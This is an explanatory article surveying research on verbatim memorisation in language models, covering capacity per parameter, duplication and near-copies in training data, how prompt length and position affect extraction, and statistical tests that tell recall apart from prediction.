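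A larger model needs fewer copies for reasons beyond its greater storage space. One possibility is that it already predicts language better, so it has less left to learn about any new passage. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models (2024)* supports this with an experiment that inserted new sequences into the training of two Pythia models. Later snapshots of the same model memorised longer sequences than earlier ones, and the 2.8B model memorised more after 20 exposures than the 160M model did after 40.

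But better knowledge of language cannot be the whole explanation. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained models on random strings of 100 zeros and ones, which contain no patterns to learn, and larger models still memorised them after fewer presentations. When they replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through training, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had first risen. The models had apparently learned a reusable way of storing strings, and the largest one-layer model memorised some of the new ones after a single presentation.

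### How much fits into the weights

Random data also makes it possible to measure a model's total capacity. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits of information, so each sequence carries 704. A model that gives the sequence x a probability p(x) can encode it in −log₂ p(x) bits, and the saving is the amount it has memorised:

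memorised bits = 704 − (−log₂ p(x))

An untrained model that treats all tokens as equally likely saves nothing. A model that is certain of every token saves all 704 bits.

Morris and colleagues added up the bits saved over data sets of increasing size. The total rose and then levelled off, and they took that level as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters had a capacity of about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete sequences. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

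Once the data outgrow this capacity, the total amount memorised stays roughly constant, so the average per sequence must fall. With real web text, Morris et al. found that models began to improve on unseen text at about this point. They suggest that a model without room for more individual passages has to store what the passages have in common. The extraction rate also fell as the training set grew. Models trained on very small sets completed every training passage from a 32-token prefix, while those trained on very large sets completed training passages no more often than unseen ones, so ordinary prediction could account for all their successes.

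This last result applies to text with every duplicate removed. Real training sets contain repeated text, and a model can use much of its capacity on a small part of the data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be less than 0.002 bits per token if spread evenly, but the model could still hold a few famous books in full.

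The estimate of 3.6 bits per parameter is also compatible with the finding that GPT-J can reproduce 8 GB of the Pile, counting repeats. At that rate GPT-J would hold only about 2.7 GB, but it needs to store a repeated passage only once, and it needs few bits for text it can largely predict.

Nguyen and colleagues obtained only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter with their random strings, rather than 3.6, though they too found that capacity grew in proportion to model size. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute this proportionality and attribute the earlier findings to short training and limited tuning. They trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random facts, showing each fact as many as 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest model that learned them all. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts.

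However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for every entity and relation and grew with the number of facts. Some of the information may be stored there. Language models also process most of their training text far fewer than 40,000 times. The result is a good reason to treat 3.6 bits as a lower bound on what a model could store, but it is weak evidence of how much a model memorises in ordinary training.

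### Has the 2022 forecast held?

Carlini and colleagues expected memorisation to get worse as models grew, "at least without active mitigations". This has held for models trained on the same data, both in every family that Chen and colleagues tested and in the controlled experiments. Larger Llama 2 models also assign much higher probability to the same memorised passages, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) found few studies of how verbatim memorisation grows with model size in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller data set.

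Developers have increased the amount of training data as well as model size from one generation to the next, so a newer model can memorise a smaller share of its training data but more text in total. For example, a model that memorises 1% of 1 trillion tokens has memorised 10 billion tokens, while a successor that memorises 0.3% of 10 trillion has memorised 30 billion.

Something like this may have happened with OLMo. Chen and colleagues found a lower rate in OLMo 3 than in OLMo 2 at the same model size, and attributed the drop to the larger training set. Since the two rates were close, they inferred that the absolute amount memorised had still grown. That is plausible but uncertain, because their samples came from different sources for the two generations. The forecast has therefore held for the share of a fixed data set and probably for the absolute amount, but a newer model does not necessarily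 memorise a larger share of its own training data. Outsiders cannot check this for most leading commercial models, because the developers do not publish the training data.

The proviso about mitigations also matters. *Apertus (2025)* describes open models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained with Goldfish loss, which skips selected tokens when adjusting the weights. The developers put book passages into the training data up to 128 times, then prompted the models with up to 5,000 tokens of the original text. At both sizes, the outputs were no closer to the true continuations than they were for books outside the training data.

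## How recall grows with repetition in the training data

A developer who wants a large model can still choose how many copies of each text to train it on, so the effect of repetition matters in practice. Carlini and colleagues measured it by comparing bands of the duplication-normalised sample, from passages with 2 copies in the Pile to passages with about 900. The extraction rate rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of copies, n:

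extraction rate ≈ a + b × log₂(n)

The values of a and b depend on the model and the prompt length. Each doubling of n adds b percentage points, so going from 10 copies to 20 raises the rate as much as going from 400 to 800. One extra copy therefore raises the rate far more for rare text than for common text.

The models rarely reproduced passages that had only a few copies in the training data. One exception, which GPT-J completed correctly, is a piece of C++ code that occurs just twice in the Pile. The code defines one property after another in the same pattern, which makes it easy to complete. Other rare passages that GPT-J reproduced also tended to be easy to complete.

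When prompted with 150 tokens, GPT-Neo 2.7B reproduced 53.6% of passages that appeared 100 times in its training data. Carlini et al. give 15.8% for 100 copies in their comparison of scoring rules. That figure must come from a different model or prompt length, so the number of copies alone does not determine the rate.

### Blank space in T5's training data

Recall rose much less regularly with repetition in T5, which learned by restoring a random 15% of the tokens in each passage after they had been deleted. T5 has no prefix and suffix to test, so Carlini and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if the model restored every missing token. For a 200-token passage, that means filling in 30 tokens from the other 170. The 3-billion-parameter T5 did this for only 3.5% of passages with 100 copies in the training data.

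More copies usually, but not always, meant more recall. T5 memorised at least 6.2% of the passages with 138 to 158 copies but less than 5.1% of those with 159 to 196. Both limits allow for an error of three standard deviations, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The team read the passages and found that most of those with 138 to 158 copies consisted mainly of whitespace. A model can restore a missing blank in a row of blanks without having memorised anything. Other bands had a milder form of the problem because they contained many nearly identical passages.

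### What happens when developers remove the copies

If repetition increases recall, removing duplicates before training should reduce it. Lee and colleagues had already trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on three versions of C4: the original, one without exact duplicates and one without near-duplicates.

Exact removal works on strings. A program uses a suffix array to find every string of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once, then deletes the repeats. Near-duplicate removal usually works on whole documents. A program breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few tokens and compares the two sets of runs:

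Jaccard similarity = number of runs in both documents / number of runs in either

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so developers use MinHash, which estimates the similarity of documents from short summaries. They then drop documents that are too similar to another. For SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token data set, developers used runs of 13 tokens and a similarity threshold of 0.8, which removed almost half of the original data.

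Carlini and colleagues tested Lee's three models on passages grouped by their number of copies in the original C4. For passages with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained on the original data reproduced 3.6% and the model trained without exact duplicates reproduced 1.2%. Removing duplicates reduced extraction for passages with up to about 100 copies but made no difference beyond that. Passages with at least 408 copies had a significantly higher extraction rate than any group with fewer copies.

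Carlini et al. suggest that some copies had survived, since any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes is imperfect and "duplicate" has more than one valid definition. For example, two 1,000-token web pages that share a 200-token licence have 188 of their 1,788 runs of 13 tokens in common. Their similarity is about 0.11, far below the 0.8 threshold, so document-level removal keeps both. Exact removal would catch that licence, but it would miss two copies of a 100-token notice that name different companies a third and two-thirds of the way through. The longest string those copies share is only 33 tokens.

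Much heavily repeated text comes from templates, which produce this kind of variation. That would explain why removing duplicates failed for the passages with the most copies.

### What a near-copy is worth

Surviving near-copies matter only if a model learns from them. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much they contribute in *The mosaic memory of large language models*. They wrote artificial 100-token passages, chose at random which ones to insert into a training set, and added altered versions of each chosen passage. After training a model further on this data, they checked how well its probabilities separated the inserted passages from those left out. They then worked out how many exact copies would have given the same separation. Dividing that number by the number of altered versions gives the value of one near-copy, where 1 means it is as good as an exact copy.

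| Change to the 100-token passage | Value in exact copies (GPT-Neo 1.3B) |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 | 0.70 |
| 10 tokens replaced | 0.65 |
| Order of 10% of token pairs reversed | 0.53 |
| 50 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Models from Google, Microsoft and Meta gave similar results for replaced tokens. The separation test is more sensitive than exact extraction, but near-copies contributed similarly when Shilov and colleagues measured approximate extraction.

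Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning. GPT-4o's paraphrases shared the most four-token runs with the original and counted the most, while Llama's shared the fewest and counted the least. Replacing 15 tokens at random badly damaged the meaning, but the resulting near-copy still counted as 0.43 of an exact copy, more than any paraphrase.

This balance may shift in stronger models. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable. This finding is about what a model learns from each document, which need not include the exact words. Wei and colleagues compared paraphrases with identical copies in Hubble, the suite of models they trained with inserted texts. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on many paraphrases of a biography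 was better at supplying personal details from the name alone than one trained on the same number of identical copies. Varied wording can therefore improve recall of facts while adding little to verbatim recall.

Near-copies are common in real training data. Shilov and colleagues took 100 passages that each had about 1,000 exact copies in SlimPajama and searched 5% of the data set for variants. From this sample, they estimated that each passage had around 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits, each with the same effect on memorization as 0.6 to 1 exact copies. If these effects simply add up, a passage with 1,000 exact copies has the effect of 3,400 to 5,000. Some variants came from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which follow a single template. Removing exact 50-token matches would still leave about 2,500 variants per passage within 20 edits.

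Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye had already found the same problem in the Pile in *Mosaic Memory* (2024). Almost 30% of the Pile's duplicated passages had at least one variant with no more than four tokens replaced, and 10% had as many such variants as exact copies. They argue that these near-duplicates confound any study that relies on naturally occurring duplicates, including the ICLR paper.

The confounding does not necessarily change the slope of the line, however. If every passage had k times as many effective copies as its count suggests, then

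a + b × log₂(kn) = (a + b × log₂ k) + b × log₂(n)

If the ratio of near-copies to exact copies were the same at every count, the whole line would move up and each doubling would still add b points. The rates for individual bands are harder to trust, especially at low counts, where a passage with three exact copies may have dozens of near-copies.

### Is repetition the cause?

Near-copies make the count of repetitions too low. Repeated text may also be easier to predict. Licences, cookie notices and page templates are both common and formulaic, so a model might complete them often even if the number of copies had no effect. Comparing text that naturally repeats at different rates cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of predictability.

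Random assignment can show whether repetition itself increases recall. Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many copies of each text to insert into the training data, and left some texts out altogether. They also removed 7,540 documents that matched an inserted text, so that the counts would be accurate. Apart from chance differences, the groups of texts differed only in the number of copies, and recall still rose with repetition.

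How many copies it takes depends on the measure. When an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to lower its average loss significantly. Exact recall showed no difference until 16 copies. In the model of the same size trained on 500 billion tokens, Wei et al. tested how often an inserted book passage had a lower loss than one left out, where 50% would be chance:

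| Copies inserted | Inserted passage has the lower loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.9% |
| 4 | 55.6% |
| 16 | 73.2% |
| 64 | 99.6% |
| 256 | 100% |

A failure to extract a passage with a few copies therefore does not mean that those copies had no effect on the model.

Random assignment balances ease of prediction only on average, but researchers can also balance it directly. Von Arx and Dieudonné (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, scored excerpts from Project Gutenberg books with a model that had never trained on the books. They discarded excerpts it already seemed to have memorized, then formed 12 groups of 2,810 excerpts that were equally hard to predict, and inserted each group into the training data between 1 and 128 times.

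Training a new model is expensive, so *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses a statistical method, difference-in-differences, on text that a model processes at different times. It subtracts the improvement on passages that the model has not yet trained on from the improvement on those that it has:

effect of training = (change on trained passages) − (change on untrained passages)

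Suppose the average loss falls from 3.0 to 2.6 on the first group and from 3.0 to 2.9 on the second. The model improved by 0.1 on text in general, so training on the first group accounts for the other 0.3 of that group's drop. This holds only if the loss would have fallen equally on both groups without that training. The method isolates the effect of training on a passage, but it does not by itself measure how that effect grows with each copy.

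Together with the insertion experiments, this is strong evidence that repeated training causes recall. But repetition does not guarantee recall, because models can forget a text without further exposure to it. When Wei and colleagues inserted all the copies in the first quarter of training, the finished 1-billion-parameter model had not memorised the texts. It memorised more when they inserted the copies in the last quarter than when they spread them throughout training.

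The position of a passage also matters. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) placed passages from Gutenberg books about 4,000 tokens after the start of the context window, the stretch of text that the model processes at once. Verbatim recall stayed low at every model size tested, even for the most repeated passages. The text before each passage also varied, so depth alone may not explain the result.

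It is harder to establish whether a model can memorise a passage after seeing it once. *Position* (2026), a review of research on how models change during training, concludes that verbatim memorisation needs substantial repetition. It attributes many apparent exceptions to templates or common patterns that the model reconstructs. The C++ passage that GPT-J reproduced, which had two copies in the training data, fits this explanation well.

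### Simple and complex text with the same number of copies

Even if repetition causes recall, some texts may need fewer copies than others. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (Arnold, 2025) tested this on 150-token passages from the ICLR paper's sample, using a geometric measure of their complexity.

An older language model, BERT, turned each token of a passage into a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The points from one passage usually lie close to a much simpler shape, as a crumpled sheet of paper is still a surface even though it fills a three-dimensional box. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions within that shape. Arnold estimated it from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. In theory, if the shape has d dimensions, the median ratio of the second distance to the first is

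2^(1/d)

The second neighbour is typically 41% further away than the first in two dimensions, but only 8% further away in nine. A passage from a website's privacy policy had an intrinsic dimension of 2.08, while a description of towns and wildlife around an African lake had one of 9.07.

Arnold compared simple and complex passages within three ranges of repetition:

| Copies in the Pile | Effect of greater complexity on recall |
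|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | Lower recall in all four GPT-Neo models |
| 10 to 99 | Somewhat lower in large models, slightly higher in small ones |
| 100 to 999 | Almost none |

Ease of prediction seems to matter for rare text, but enough repetition overrides it. Arnold suggests that small models may memorise complex passages because they cannot compress them. This is speculative, since each point on the curves averages at most 40 passages.

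Near-copies could also explain the result at low counts. Arnold counted only exact duplicates, and a privacy policy with five of them probably has many variants on other websites, whereas a travel description probably has few. The simpler passages may therefore have had more copies, in effect, than complex passages with the same count. Each range also spans a factor of ten, so the exact counts of simple and complex passages may differ within a range. An experiment that inserted both kinds of passage equally often would distinguish between these explanations.

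### Counts from recent open models

More recent open models show the same broad pattern, though with very different rates. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, gave models the first 50 tokens of training documents and checked whether randomly sampled continuations reproduced the next 50. They grouped the results by how often the full 100 tokens occur in the training data. Comma is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on openly licensed text, and DFM Decoder is a version of Comma trained further, mostly on Danish text. The table gives the share of continuations that matched, with the number of prompts in brackets.

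| Model and training data | One copy | 2 to 9 copies | 10 or more copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, Common Pile | 0.9% (938) | 1.1% (36) | 48.5% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Common Pile | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (36) | 45.0% (26) |
| DFM Decoder, Danish Dynaword | 0.6% (941) | 4.4% (57) | 100% (2) |
| OLMo 3 32B, Dolma 3 | 0.2% (86) | 0.9% (703) | 2.8% (211) |

Comma's jump to 48.5% is large but imprecise, because with 26 prompts the 95% margin is about 19 percentage points either way. The 100% for Danish text comes from just two prompts. The middle group is too small to show whether a few extra copies made a difference.

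OLMo 3 has more than four times as many parameters as Comma but reproduced far less of its most repeated text. OLMo 3's training data is about 13 times larger, which may dilute the effect of ten copies, much as the larger data set did in Hubble. The most repeated group also has no upper limit on the number of copies, so Comma's 26 passages may have been repeated many more times than OLMo 3's 211.

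Roughly 40% of Comma's matches came from passages with one copy in the data, which exact deduplication would have left alone. With ten samples per prompt, the rates imply about 84 matches from the 938 passages with one copy and 126 from the 26 passages with ten or more. But a passage with one copy may still have appeared several times in training. Comma trained on 2 trillion tokens from a data set of about 464 billion, so it processed the average passage more than four times. The count of copies also excludes near-copies.

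## How the prompt determines what is recalled

A model's size and the number of copies in its training data are fixed after training, but the user still chooses the prompt. The ICLR paper's third result is that models reproduce more text when the prompt is longer. GPT-J reproduced 33% of the passages in the duplication-normalised sample when the prompt was 50 tokens long, and 65% when it was 450. The rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the prompt's length, so each doubling added roughly 10 percentage points.

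A model reproduces some memorised text only under favourable conditions, such as a long prompt, which Carlini and colleagues call the discoverability phenomenon. A longer prompt is more specific. Many web pages may share the same 50 tokens of a template, but fewer share the same 450, so the longer prompt has fewer likely continuations.

### Prompt length or passage length?

In the main experiment, prompt length and passage length changed together, so a 450-token prompt always came from a 500-token passage. Text that repeats in blocks of 500 tokens might be easier to memorise, so an effect attributed to longer prompts could instead come from the choice of passages.

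To separate the effect of prompt length from that of passage length, Carlini et al. took passages of 100 to 500 tokens that each appeared the same number of times in the training data. They prompted GPT-J with openings of different lengths from each passage and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens. A 500-token passage, for example, could supply both a 50-token prompt and a 450-token one. At any given prompt length, the rate of reproduction was almost the same for long and short passages, so the longer prompts were responsible for the rise in the rate.

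Longer prompts also make text easier to predict without memorization. On the uniform sample, GPT-2 XL, which was not trained on the Pile, was nearly twice as accurate with 950-token prompts as with 50-token ones. But it succeeded far too rarely for this effect to explain a 32-point rise.

A longer prompt helps only if the model has memorised text that shorter prompts did not elicit. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) reports diminishing returns from longer prefixes, and most of the book passages tested could not be extracted even from Llama 3.1 70B. The benefit also depends on the length of the suffix. In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), longer prompts elicited more memorised 50-token suffixes but made less difference to four-token names such as "United States of America",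 which a model can often produce without a specific cue.

### Hard to extract, hard to audit

The discoverability phenomenon makes training text harder to steal, since outsiders seldom have a long, exact prefix. It also makes accidental copying less likely. Carlini and colleagues cite a report that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, rarely produced memorised code in ordinary use and did so mostly when the prompt contained long excerpts close to the training data. They suggest that companies could reduce the risk by limiting the length of prompts.

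A developer who audits a model with short prompts and finds little may have missed much of what it memorised. In the normalised sample, 50-token prompts extracted only about half as much memorised text as 450-token prompts, and nobody knows how much more even longer prompts would have extracted. Carlini et al. knew of no way to find the rarer memorised text without long prompts from the training data.

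### Moving the prefix

A prompt's position can matter even more than its length. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* describes models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on web text and Gutenberg books. Each book sequence was 8,192 tokens long, which exactly filled the context window. The researchers used 500 different sequences for each repetition count from 1 to 128.

Given the first 50 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of the 500 sequences with 128 copies. Limiting prompt length would not have protected these sequences. Longer prefixes from the start of the sequence reduced recall in the two smaller models, while the largest model did about equally well with short and long prefixes.

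The researchers then took the prefix from further into the sequence, and recall fell sharply. In one example, the 1-billion-parameter model continued a sequence almost perfectly when the prefix began at its first token. When the prefix began 128 tokens later, the model got only the first few tokens of the continuation right, and when it began 2,048 tokens later, the model produced scattered fragments and repetitive sentences. Longer prefixes helped considerably at these later starting points, but recall never reached the level seen with prefixes from the start of the sequence.

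The researchers conclude that models rely heavily on the earliest tokens in the window to retrieve what follows. Each document opens with a special marker, but hiding it from the smallest model made almost no difference to prompts from the very start, so the text itself can trigger recall.

These findings are compatible with the ICLR result. Carlini and colleagues drew passages from anywhere in the corpus, so most of their prefixes would have begun partway through a document, and longer prefixes help in that case. *Positional Fragility* nevertheless counts the ICLR paper among studies that test only the openings of documents.

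The size of the drop may be different in ordinary models, because every copy of a book sequence began at the same point in the context window, whereas copies of a licence on the web appear at many different points. von Arx and Dieudonné also found significantly more recall from the beginning of an excerpt than from random places within it, but their experiment used a similar design. They also trained a model to fill gaps using text from both sides. Replacing the preceding text with an unrelated passage almost eliminated recall, while replacing the following text had a smaller effect.

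A passage's position can also hide how much a model has learned about it. *Positional Fragility* placed passages 4,000 tokens into the window and found that verbatim recall stayed low, but the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity on those passages fell from 82 with one copy to 3.6 with 128. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing, so the model had learned a great deal about the passages that the prefix test did not detect. A null result is therefore more convincing when the prompt starts at the beginning. The prompts in the *Apertus* tests did, so a shifted prompt cannot explain why those tests found no verbatim recall.

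### Putting other text in front

Chat systems usually place instructions, and sometimes retrieved documents, before what the user types. In *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) measured how such documents affect recall of 50,000 web passages from the Pile. They prompted three models fine-tuned to follow instructions with prefixes of 32, 64 and 128 tokens. Each prefix appeared alone, after the most relevant document from a collection of 67,655, or after the least relevant one.

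A 32-token suffix counted as extractable if its log-probability exceeded −16, which is an average probability of about 0.61 per token. This threshold is generous, since a suffix that just passes would appear about once in nine million samples from the model.

Adding text before the prefix moved more passages below the extraction threshold than above it, so it reduced extraction overall. But most extractable passages remained extractable whatever text was added, especially with longer prefixes. Most changes occurred in passages near the threshold. Some passages became extractable only after a document was added, so testing the prefix alone would miss them.

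### What models copy without a training prefix

So far every prompt has included a piece of the training data. Barmina and colleagues compared what a model can reproduce when given such a piece with its propensity, meaning how much it reproduces when the prompt is not designed to extract anything. They tested Comma, DFM Decoder and OLMo 3 32B against Common Pile, the much smaller Danish corpus Dynaword (6.8 billion tokens) and Dolma 3 (about 6 trillion), with five kinds of prompt:

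- **None:** only the marker that opens a document.
- **One word:** that marker and a common word, such as "The".
- **Everyday sentence:** one of 1,000 sentences written by volunteers for a language collection.
- **Related sentence:** one of 1,000 sentences that resemble the training data but come from sources outside it, such as newer Wikipedia articles.
- **Training prefix:** the first 50 tokens of one of 1,000 training documents.

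They discarded any sentence that appeared whole in the training data. For Dolma 3, this removed 826 of 2,000 everyday English sentences. They then sampled ten outputs of up to 256 tokens from each sentence or prefix, and 10,000 outputs in each of the other two settings, for a total of 200,000.

Software searched the full training corpus for text matching any part of each output. A match anywhere in the corpus counted, which is a much looser rule than the ICLR paper's. The first table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 20 consecutive tokens of training text, with 95% intervals in brackets. The table excludes loops in which the model repeated one phrase.

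| Prompt | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% (66.3–68.1) | 6.7% (6.2–7.2) | 49.4% (48.4–50.4) | 84.3% (83.6–85.0) |
| One word | 44.2% (43.3–45.2) | 19.4% (18.6–20.1) | 33.9% (33.0–34.9) | 39.4% (38.4–40.3) |
| Everyday sentence | 7.7% (7.0–8.5) | 9.4% (8.6–10.2) | 15.1% (14.1–16.0) | 8.9% (8.2–9.7) |
| Related sentence | 15.5% (14.4–16.7) | 12.6% (11.6–13.7) | 21.4% (19.9–23.0) | 20.4% (19.2–21.7) |
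| Training prefix | 53.5% (51.1–55.9) | 51.0% (48.6–53.4) | 41.6% (39.0–44.1) | 46.0% (43.8–48.3) |

The second table requires at least 50 consecutive tokens.

| Prompt | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | OLMo 3, Dolma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.7% (16.9–18.4) | 1.9% (1.7–2.2) | 11.0% (10.4–11.6) | 41.4% (40.4–42.4) |
| One word | 10.9% (10.3–11.5) | 6.5% (6.0–7.0) | 3.3% (2.9–3.6) | 8.6% (8.1–9.2) |
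| Everyday sentence | 0.9% (0.7–1.2) | 0.6% (0.4–0.8) | 0.4% (0.3–0.5) | 0.8% (0.5–1.1) |
| Related sentence | 2.1% (1.8–2.5) | 1.4% (1.1–1.7) | 2.8% (2.3–3.4) | 1.7% (1.3–2.1) |
| Training prefix | 13.6% (12.0–15.2) | 11.4% (9.9–13.0) | 10.1% (8.6–11.7) | 9.0% (7.6–10.5) |

The 50-token figures are better evidence of memorisation than the 20-token ones. Barmina and colleagues estimated chance matches from the prompt sentences, which average only 11 to 15 tokens, so their estimate cannot show how often a 256-token output would match 20 tokens by chance. The study has no matched control for the 50-token rule either, but Cooper and colleagues' test on newer Wikipedia articles suggests that matches this long are rarely accidental.

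Under the 50-token rule, training prefixes produced copied text roughly 12 to 27 times as often as everyday sentences and 4 to 8 times as often as related ones. Barmina et al. express such comparisons as a score:

propensity score = rate without a training prefix / (rate without a training prefix + rate with one)

A score of 0.5 means the two rates are equal. For OLMo 3, prompting with everyday sentences gives a score of about 0.08, while using no prompt gives 41.4 / (41.4 + 9.0), or 0.82. The score depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so a model that copies constantly in both settings can get the same score as one that rarely copies in either.

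Without a prompt, the model receives only the marker that opens a document. Licences, code files and templates are probably among the most likely ways for a document to begin, which would help explain the high rates of copying. The team inspected 100 unprompted OLMo 3 outputs with long matches, and 72 contained code. DFM Decoder often produced formulaic notices from old Danish newspapers, and its unprompted rate on Common Pile was low because it mostly wrote Danish. Repetition in the data does not fully explain the copying. When only matches whose first 50 tokens occur once in the corpus are counted, Comma still copied in 6.6% of unprompted outputs and 5.1% of outputs from training prefixes.

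Most of the copying from training prefixes would also fail the ICLR test. The true next 50 tokens appeared in 2.15% of outputs from Comma (1.35–3.01), 1.28% from OLMo 3 (0.67–1.98), and, for DFM Decoder, 1.93% on Common Pile (1.17–2.76) and 1.04% on Dynaword (0.55–1.62). Barmina and colleagues infer that most of the longer matches came from documents other than the one containing the prefix, though some may have begun slightly later in that document.

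### What this means for someone using a chatbot

A rate measured with training prefixes shows that the text can be recovered, which matters to a user who pastes in the start of an article or a code file and asks the model to continue. The rate doesn't measure the chance that an answer contains copied text, because few people begin a question with the exact opening of a training document. It is not an upper limit on copying either, since some models copied more with no prompt.

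Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, which have not had the further training that produces a chat assistant, and they warn against applying their rates to assistants. They also did not test prompts that name a book or its author without quoting the book.

In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave 3,696 ordinary writing tasks to chat models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, then searched 10 terabytes of web text for matches. Depending on the model, 7% to 15% of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared in that text. They found similar rates in about 73,000 real conversations with older models.

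Fifty characters is only about ten words, and many matches were stock phrases such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Longer matches were much rarer, with about 2.5% of outputs containing one of 100 characters and about 0.01% containing one of 1,000. Chance does not explain all the matches, though. Models' news articles about events before their training cut-off overlapped with the web almost twice as much as their articles about later events. People writing stories and explanations for the same prompts also copied less than the models did, with a median of zero.

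The kind of request greatly affected how much text the models reproduced, as it did for the base models. Explanatory writing produced at least three times as much overlap as creative writing, and code was especially common among the longest copies. When Aerni and colleagues instructed the models not to reproduce existing text, the average overlap for Llama 3.1 fell from around 16% to around 6%. Across the models they tested, copied strings of 600 to 700 characters still occasionally appeared.

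## Telling recall from prediction

A model can produce the correct 50 tokens without having memorised them. Given the ten times table as far as 10 × 4, any competent model will continue with 10 × 5, whether or not that page was in its training data. The prefix test counts this as extraction. A more capable model should complete more passages this way. A sceptic could therefore argue that extraction rises with model size because larger models are better at prediction.

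### Giving the same prompts to GPT-2

To test whether larger models complete more passages only because they are better at prediction, Carlini and colleagues gave their Pile prompts to the GPT-2 models, which OpenAI had trained on different web text. If that were the reason, the larger GPT-2 models should have completed more passages than the smaller ones, but the rate did not grow with model size. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the duplication-normalised sample, against 40% for the similarly sized GPT-Neo 1.3B. The passages that GPT-2 got right were largely number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens and common phrases.

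Taken at face value, these figures mean that prediction explains about 6 of GPT-Neo's 40 percentage points. But the two models had different training data, so the 6% could be too high or too low. Heavily repeated text such as software licences appears all over the web, so GPT-2 had probably memorised some of it too, in which case part of the 6% is recall. GPT-Neo had trained on large amounts of program code and biomedical writing, so it was probably better than GPT-2 at predicting new text of those kinds. If so, 6% is too low. The baseline is also a rate for the whole sample, so it cannot show whether GPT-Neo had memorised any particular passage.

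### Keeping the model and changing the text

Cooper and colleagues avoid the problem of using different models by testing one model on both passages from its training data and matched controls, which are passages of the same kind that the model cannot have seen. Its success on the controls shows how well it can reproduce text by prediction alone.

They show the need for controls with a deliberately absurd test. They asked a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 50 tokens of text word for word. It succeeded on 70.1% of 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 newer passages, so its success had nothing to do with memorisation. Without the newer passages for comparison, someone could report the first figure as a very high extraction rate.

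Earlier researchers often ran such comparisons as informal checks. Cooper et al. turn the comparison into a conformal test, a statistical test that uses only the rank of each score. The tester first chooses a way to score passages, such as the probability that the model gives to the suffix after its prefix, and a false-positive rate. This is the accepted chance of wrongly declaring an unseen passage memorised. The tester then scores N controls and calculates a p-value for the passage in question:

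p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) / (N + 1)

If p is no greater than the chosen rate, the tester declares the passage memorised.

Suppose there are 99 controls, the chosen rate is 5%, and the five highest control scores are 0.02, 0.004, 0.0009, 0.0003 and 0.0001. The results for three tested passages might then be as follows.

| Score of the tested passage | Controls at least as high | p-value | Result |
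|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.01 | Memorised |
| 0.0002 | 4 | 0.05 | Memorised |
| 0.0001 | 5 | 0.06 | No claim |

The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest control score, 0.0001, and a passage has to beat it, because a tie counts as a failure.

The false-positive rate is 5% because a passage that was not in the training data, and is otherwise like the 99 controls, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 5/100 chance of landing in the top five. This holds however the scores are distributed. With 99 controls, the p-value can't fall below 1%, and a false-positive rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

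### What the guarantee covers

The 5% is an average over all the sets of controls that the tester might have drawn. The true false-positive rate varies from one set of 99 to another, and for 95% of sets it lies between about 1.7% and 10%. The 5% is also a rate per passage, so someone who tests 1,000 unseen passages should expect about 50 false claims.

Nor does the guarantee limit the number of memorised passages that the test misses, since a prompt may fail to bring one out.

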